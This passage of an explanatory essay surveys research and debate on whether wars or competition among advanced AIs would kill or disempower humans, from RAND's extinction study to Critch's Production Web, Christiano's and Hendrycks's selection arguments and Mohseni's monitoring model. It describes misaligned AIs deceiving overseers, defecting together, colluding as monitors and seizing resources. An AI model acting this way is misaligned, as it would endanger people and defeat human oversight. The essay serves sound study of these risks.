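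In the model behind these figures, the explosions of the larger war kill about 360 million people. Soot then blocks so much sunlight that the calories from the world's main crops fall by around 90%, and billions starve within two years, assuming countries stop trading food. Roughly a billion of the model's 6.7 billion people still survive, and Australia and New Zealand suffer less than most countries. Another team of modellers expects less soot and a milder famine. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins conclude that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but would leave people much less able to deal with other threats.

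Those models describe human governments using the weapons they have now. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer describes a study of a harder case, in which an AI deliberately tries to exterminate humanity. Vermeer's team of three examined nuclear war, disease and climate change:

- **Nuclear war** would probably leave survivors, even if the AI could launch all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads.
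- **Disease** could plausibly cause extinction, but the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand could eventually revive the species.
- **Climate change** from carbon dioxide would not be enough. Deliberately heating the planet with much stronger greenhouse gases could make it uninhabitable.

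The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed: the aim of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, humans to help it and hide its actions, and the ability to carry on after society collapsed. Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. This is strong evidence against extinction as collateral damage, because if even an AI trying to kill everyone would find it very hard, a careless one should usually leave survivors.

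The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that a superintelligence need not limit itself to three known methods. It also argued that an AI could take control without killing many people, much as the Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of the country's 9 million people, and could exterminate people later. The argument about unknown methods also applies to war between AIs, but the one about surrender does not support the collateral-damage argument, because the killing would be deliberate and would happen after the fighting was over.

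RAND's three threats also leave out factories that destroy farmland, water or breathable air as a by-product. These could kill everyone without any AI intending it, so Vermeer's remark about accidents doesn't settle the question. A war between superintelligences could also cause several disasters at once, which would bring humanity much closer to extinction. If famine, disease and the loss of power each independently left 1% of people alive, only about 8,000 people would survive all three. But the actual survival rates can't simply be multiplied, because a remote island with its own food might escape all three disasters, while hungry people elsewhere would be more likely to die of disease.

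Greenblatt's estimates assume AIs powerful enough to defeat humanity. If misaligned AIs took over, he expects that about half of all people would die, and he puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. Roughly 15 percentage points of that extinction risk come from industrial expansion, and about 4 come from AIs that actively want to kill people. He estimates that the takeover itself, including failed attempts, would kill about a quarter of people on average but would have only a 5% chance of causing extinction if industrial expansion had not already done so. Greenblatt calls the essay "pretty low-effort notes", and the numbers are guesses rather than the output of a model.

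The takeover figure is the closest of these to deaths in a war between AIs, though a war could be worse because the AIs would be fighting each other as well as people. Greenblatt also thinks weaker AIs may kill a larger share of people, since they would find it harder to win otherwise. The industrial deaths are harder to attribute to war. They count as war deaths if the AIs ruin the environment because they are racing to arm themselves. But if a misaligned AI wins and later covers the Earth with factories, the people this kills would have died even if it had won without a fight.

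### Would the AIs' defences shelter people?

People's chances of survival also depend on whether attack or defence is easier. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI is often offence-dominant, meaning that attacking is easier or cheaper than defending. For example, a new disease can spread before anyone has a vaccine. Power and water companies often run old software that they can't easily take offline to repair, and an attacker needs only one flaw that they have missed.

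Vitalik Buterin's plan to change this is called d/acc, short for defensive acceleration. It would speed up technologies that protect people without making anyone better at attacking, such as cleaner indoor air, early detection of disease, secure software and local supplies of food and energy. Buterin proposed it in 2023 and added two fallbacks in January 2025, in case defence developed too slowly. Governments could make the users, deployers and developers of AI liable for harm, and prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two.

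In July 2025 Buterin applied the idea to *AI 2027*, a scenario whose darker ending has an AI killing people with engineered diseases. He objected that the scenario gives the attacker astonishing new technology while the defenders hardly improve. If the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, he argued, a slightly weaker one should be able to fit buildings with air filters and sensors by then. This is a good reply to the claim that a superintelligent attacker must always win, but it assumes that one of the capable AIs wants to protect people, or at least does what they ask.

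An AI that cared only about itself would build some defences that also helped people. The Foresight Institute proposes computer systems that stay secure however intelligent the attacker is, and such systems could protect a power grid that people and AIs share. But the AI would have no use for vaccines, clean air or stores of grain. It would protect its chips and its own electricity, and people could starve even if its data centres were perfectly defended.

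Strong defences can also make war more likely. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, because a side that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues want similar agreements not to fortify data centres. Installing air filters, stockpiling food and building data centres far from cities avoid this problem, since they protect people without making any AI safer from its rivals. These measures don't depend on an AI's goodwill, but people would have to take them before the fighting began.

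## If the AIs kept the peace, would people be safe?

Even without a war, AIs could rob people or crowd them out. The economist Robin Hanson expects law to prevent this. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compares living among vastly more capable machines to retiring abroad. Retirees have little labour to sell and may not share the locals' values, but they can live well as long as the locals respect their property. If the AIs applied the same law to people as to each other, people could live on what they own.

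In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson explains why AIs might obey such a law without caring about people. Today's workers could kill all the retirees and take their savings, but Hanson thinks fear of punishment and disapproval restrains them more than kindness does. Anyone who starts such an attack must also fear being the target of the next one.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with the victim of any attack. Plotters have to win over a majority of the powerful in secret, and everyone they approach has a reason to report them.

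The fear of being robbed next gives an AI less reason to spare humanity than it seems. Suppose ten equally strong AIs rob humanity, and six of them later rob the other four. Each of the six gains two-thirds of what it had, and each of the four loses everything. An AI with an equal chance of being any of the ten breaks even on average, so if it doesn't mind risk, it only has to worry about what the fighting destroys. But as Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights*, robbery does more harm than that, because people who expect it stop working and investing. The Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned harvests between 1918 and 1921, and the Russian economy collapsed.

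Assadi, who works for the AI company Mechanize, thinks this deterrent would protect people even after their labour became worthless. He names three exceptions. A single AI might be strong enough to need nobody's cooperation. Several AIs might coordinate so well that they no longer needed property law. Or they might settle on the rule that only AIs can own things, so robbing people would not make any AI feel less secure. To prevent the third, *Might law save us from uncaring AI* recommends having many kinds of AI and human-machine hybrids, all under the same laws, so that no obvious line separates AIs from people.

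Property law also doesn't help people who own nothing. They would depend on charity, as they would in Bostrom's multipolar world. Hanson proposes insurance for them that would pay out from a worldwide portfolio of AI-related assets if AI suddenly took most jobs.

### Making peace pay

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, model the choice between war and peace as a game between humanity and a misaligned AI:

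| | AI attacks | AI does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People do not attack** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the two sides can't solve it with a contract not to attack, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce the contract. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in exchange for computing power. In the model, each such exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained by a surprise attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore want AIs to have the right to make contracts, own property and sue.

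The result depends on how much each side values later gains. Salib and Goldstein write that if the sides valued them less, peace would in general just need more exchanges. But if each exchange is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000 in total, which is less than the gain from attacking. Larger gains from each exchange would reverse this, and all the numbers are illustrative. Mutual attack is also a stable outcome, because a side that expects to be attacked still does best by attacking.

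Trade can continue only if people have something to sell, and they may, even if AIs are better at everything. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would give up $500 of work, so she saves money by paying an accountant $300. Similarly, an AI that is short of chips could hire people to look after its servers, since people don't run on chips. An AI that is short of energy would have no such reason, because people need energy too. Salib and Goldstein accept that this AI would want to seize the power supply and let people starve. They also accept that trade wouldn't restrain an AI that could defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself, though they think some superintelligences wouldn't be that powerful.

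### A balance of power without people

Quora co-founder Adam D'Angelo asked on Twitter why a balance of power between AIs could not keep the law in force. Yudkowsky replied that superintelligences able to verify each other's promises would form a natural coalition, with a balance of power among them "but not with us in it".

D'Angelo said that prosecutors and defence lawyers also share a jargon and deal with each other constantly, yet the legal system mostly works for everyone else. Yudkowsky answered that lawyers could not casually exterminate everyone else. D'Angelo said lawyers would not want to even if they could. Yudkowsky replied that building an AI with such values is the alignment problem.

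They also disagreed about why AIs would kill people. Yudkowsky suggested that AIs might kill people to stop them from building rivals or to use the atoms in their bodies, or might boil the oceans by using them to cool fusion plants. D'Angelo thought that stopping people from building AIs would be easier than killing everyone, that an AI with so much power could easily preserve humanity, and that atoms were not scarce. He argued that someone who kills an ant in the house doesn't hunt down every ant outside.

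D'Angelo is right that wiping out humanity is an inefficient way to stop people from making chips. The answer about the oceans is weaker, because an AI that can easily preserve people still needs a reason to do it. A slight reason might be enough, given Greenblatt's estimate that sparing people would take well under a billionth of the available resources. But people's safety would then depend on the AIs' values again, which Hanson had hoped to avoid.

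The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* disputes Hanson's argument about precedent. A farmer can take eggs from a hen without his neighbours thinking him a thief or refusing to trade with him. AIs could likewise respect each other's property but not people's. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and require its human residents to obey them. Anyone would expect the humans to overthrow the mice eventually, even without being able to predict when.

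Unlike hens on a farm, people start out owning nearly everything, and AIs would acquire their property under the same laws. If one AI has lent money to a company with human shareholders, another AI that seizes the company's factory robs the lender too. AIs would therefore find it harder to rob only people, though they could settle their claims on each other first.

Unfortunately, the abilities that would help AIs avoid war would also help them do without a shared law. An AI that can inspect a partner's mind can check whether the partner would ever rob it, regardless of how the partner treats people. Assadi doubts that AIs will trust each other so fully, partly because one side could hide a back door in a jointly built enforcer. If he is right, people have better legal protection, but the AIs are more likely to fight.

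### When trade stops protecting people

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, works out how long people could rely on being useful. Suppose an AI could produce a fraction *θ* of its full output without people. Since it would lose only 1 − *θ* by doing without them, an AI that does not care about people will give them at most that share of the world's resources. If people need a share *x* to be as well off as they were before AI, trade can protect them only while

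1 − *θ* > *x*.

The share must also be large enough to keep people working. If AI lets people produce twenty times as much from the same resources, *x* is 5%, and trade can keep people as well off as before only while the AI would lose more than 5% of its output without them. The AI's capability does not matter directly, because greater capability raises its output with and without people in the same proportion. Even when trade could protect people, an AI with strong bargaining power may pay them only enough to keep them working. If several groups can supply the same thing, they also undercut each other.

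People might also threaten to damage the AI's property. In Mohseni's model this increases the share they can demand, but the threat matters less as the AI's output grows. A threat to destroy 10 units of output is serious for an AI that produces 100 but trivial for one that produces 10,000.

Mohseni tests whether people stay as well off as before AI, a much higher standard than survival. An AI that could get everything it wanted without taking people's land, energy or materials would leave them no worse off, even if it had no use for them. The bargaining model also treats all AIs as a single party. Mohseni replies to Hanson that once people have no leverage, the law must be enforced by an AI that either cares about them or has a built-in constraint. But in Hanson's argument, the enforcers only have to fear for their own property. The farmer-and-hen example is therefore a better objection to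 Hanson than Mohseni's model is.

### An economy that outgrows people

Critch, who told the flash-war stories, also describes how people could die in an economy at peace. In the Production Web, one of the stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, companies adopt software that does their managers' jobs, and companies that refuse to adopt it fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with each other, learn to make almost anything with robots, and give their remaining workers generous retirement packages. Goods become so cheap that regulators cannot show any harm to consumers. By the time people realise that the companies' goals don't include keeping humans alive, they depend on the companies too much to stop them, and farmland, drinking water and oxygen slowly run out.

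Critch retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules boom, and the others relax their own rules or fall behind.

In the fastest version, automated organisations that trade on their own behalf win people over with free homes and robot-run farms, and broker the abolition of nuclear weapons. Three of them then cover the Earth with factories. When one starts to pull ahead, they sign a treaty dividing the planet into three sectors to avoid a conflict. The peace holds, but people die because the treaty doesn't limit their growth. If it had also set aside enough farmland in every sector, none of the three would have fallen behind by sparing people.

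Critch calls this pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, one that reaches the same outcome whichever agent carries out each step. For example, when a group of friends walks to a restaurant, it doesn't matter who leads, and if one stops to look in a shop window, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. In the Production Web, the process is competition to produce more. Fixing or shutting down one company would not stop it, because another would take its place, so Critch also wants to reduce the competitive pressure.

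The blogger Scott Alexander described the same pattern in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), where he asked who keeps a system going if everyone hates it. His answer is Moloch, a figure from an Allen Ginsberg poem, who stands for competition that forces every party to give up something they all value, also known as a multipolar trap. In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so they earn nothing. If they all run filters that cost $300 a month, each earns $700. But a farm that then switches its filter off earns $999, so without enforcement they all end up earning nothing again.

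### Would aligned companies let their owners die?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the method of training AIs on human feedback, asked Critch why companies would end up maximising production if their AIs served the shareholders. He argued that competition might force a company to automate and reinvest nearly everything, but would not determine what the company eventually did with its wealth. If oxygen were running out, an aligned AI would work as hard to secure it as it had worked to build factories.

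Christiano also thought that looking after people would cost too little to ruin a company. He estimated that if one company reinvested 95% of its income and spent the rest on people, while everyone else reinvested 99%, its share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. Simple compounding gives a loss of only about a third. Christiano saw more danger in insecure property rights or a war between blocs that reinvested at different rates.

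Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees and that competition reduces it. In his scenario, a company's board at first regularly checks whether its automated chief executive does what the board wants. The checks slow the company down, so the board cuts them back, even after the AI warns that this will make its decisions worse. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting back, but they fail to agree to do so. Christiano considers an AI simply misaligned if it keeps its board content while drifting away from what the board really wants.

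Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, added that honest superintelligent advisers would tell the leaders of the great powers that they were about to die. He argued that only a few governments would then need to agree, and that they have regulated companies and invaded small countries over much smaller threats. Critch was less confident. He put the chance that two or more cultures would race each other into extinction this century at 10% or more, and the chance of one AI taking over the world at about 3%.

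Christiano and Shulman have the stronger argument if the AIs are honest with their owners, because the people the Production Web kills would give almost anything to stop it. Critch's story still helps explain why people might tolerate slightly misaligned AIs and check them less and less.

Christiano had told a similar story in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), but with misalignment as the cause. In the first part, people train AIs to improve easily measured things, such as the rate of reported crime, when they actually want to be safe. As the AIs become more powerful, the measurements improve while the world gets worse. In the second part, training produces some AIs that seek influence for its own sake and behave well while that helps them. A war or natural disaster then disrupts society, and many of them stop obeying at once. So even a limited war between states that no AI started could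 cause people to lose control of AIs.

### Selection for selfishness

Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition would also change the AIs. Natural selection applies to them because they differ from one another, developers copy and adapt the successful ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Companies and armies that give their AIs more freedom and fewer ethical constraints may beat their rivals, so later generations would increasingly consist of AIs that are good at gaining resources and avoiding control. Hendrycks calls such AIs selfish because their behaviour spreads their own kind at others' expense, whether or not they intend it.

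The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object that AI development is more like domestication. Breeders chose friendly dogs to have puppies, and developers can likewise retire an AI that disobeys. This is the strongest reply to Hendrycks as long as developers are willing to give up some profit for obedience and can tell which AIs are obedient.

Mohseni's model shows when each side is right. If AIs grow in proportion to the resources they keep, selfish AIs spread whenever their expected penalty is smaller than the share that aligned AIs leave to people. Suppose aligned AIs leave 10%, and monitors catch half of the selfish AIs and confiscate 15% of the resources of those they catch. The expected penalty is 7.5%, so selfish AIs spread. But if people can live on 0.1% and aligned AIs leave only that much, the same penalty is more than enough to stop selfish AIs from spreading. So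 if Christiano is right that supporting people takes few resources, selection for selfish AIs is also easier to control.

Monitoring becomes fragile if the monitors are AIs from the same population. Suppose aligned AIs again leave 10%, the expected penalty is 20% when every monitor is honest, and selfish monitors never report anyone. Once more than half of the AIs are selfish, the expected penalty falls below 10% and the selfish ones take over. Mohseni recommends drawing the monitors from outside the population they watch.

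### Losing influence without a fight

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control even if no AI ever tried to take it. Economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas. As AIs take over these roles, that reason weakens. When people lose influence in one area, they also lose it in others. For example, a government that gets its money from AI companies has less need to please voters, and the companies can use their wealth to shape its laws. This is a problem for Hanson's retirees, whose savings are safe only while a government protects them.

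The strongest criticism of Kulveit and colleagues' argument resembles Shulman's reply to Critch. If people have capable AIs that really serve them, those AIs can point out the loss of influence and help people organise against it while they still have votes and property. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that any country that slows down alone will fall behind, but that makes an agreement to slow down difficult, not impossible. People can also lose influence and survive, as many retirees have little influence and live comfortably.

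Mohseni mentions a less comforting precedent. The United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work, without anyone waging war on them. Unlike horses, people have property, votes and advisers, but they would have to use them while governments still needed people as taxpayers and soldiers.
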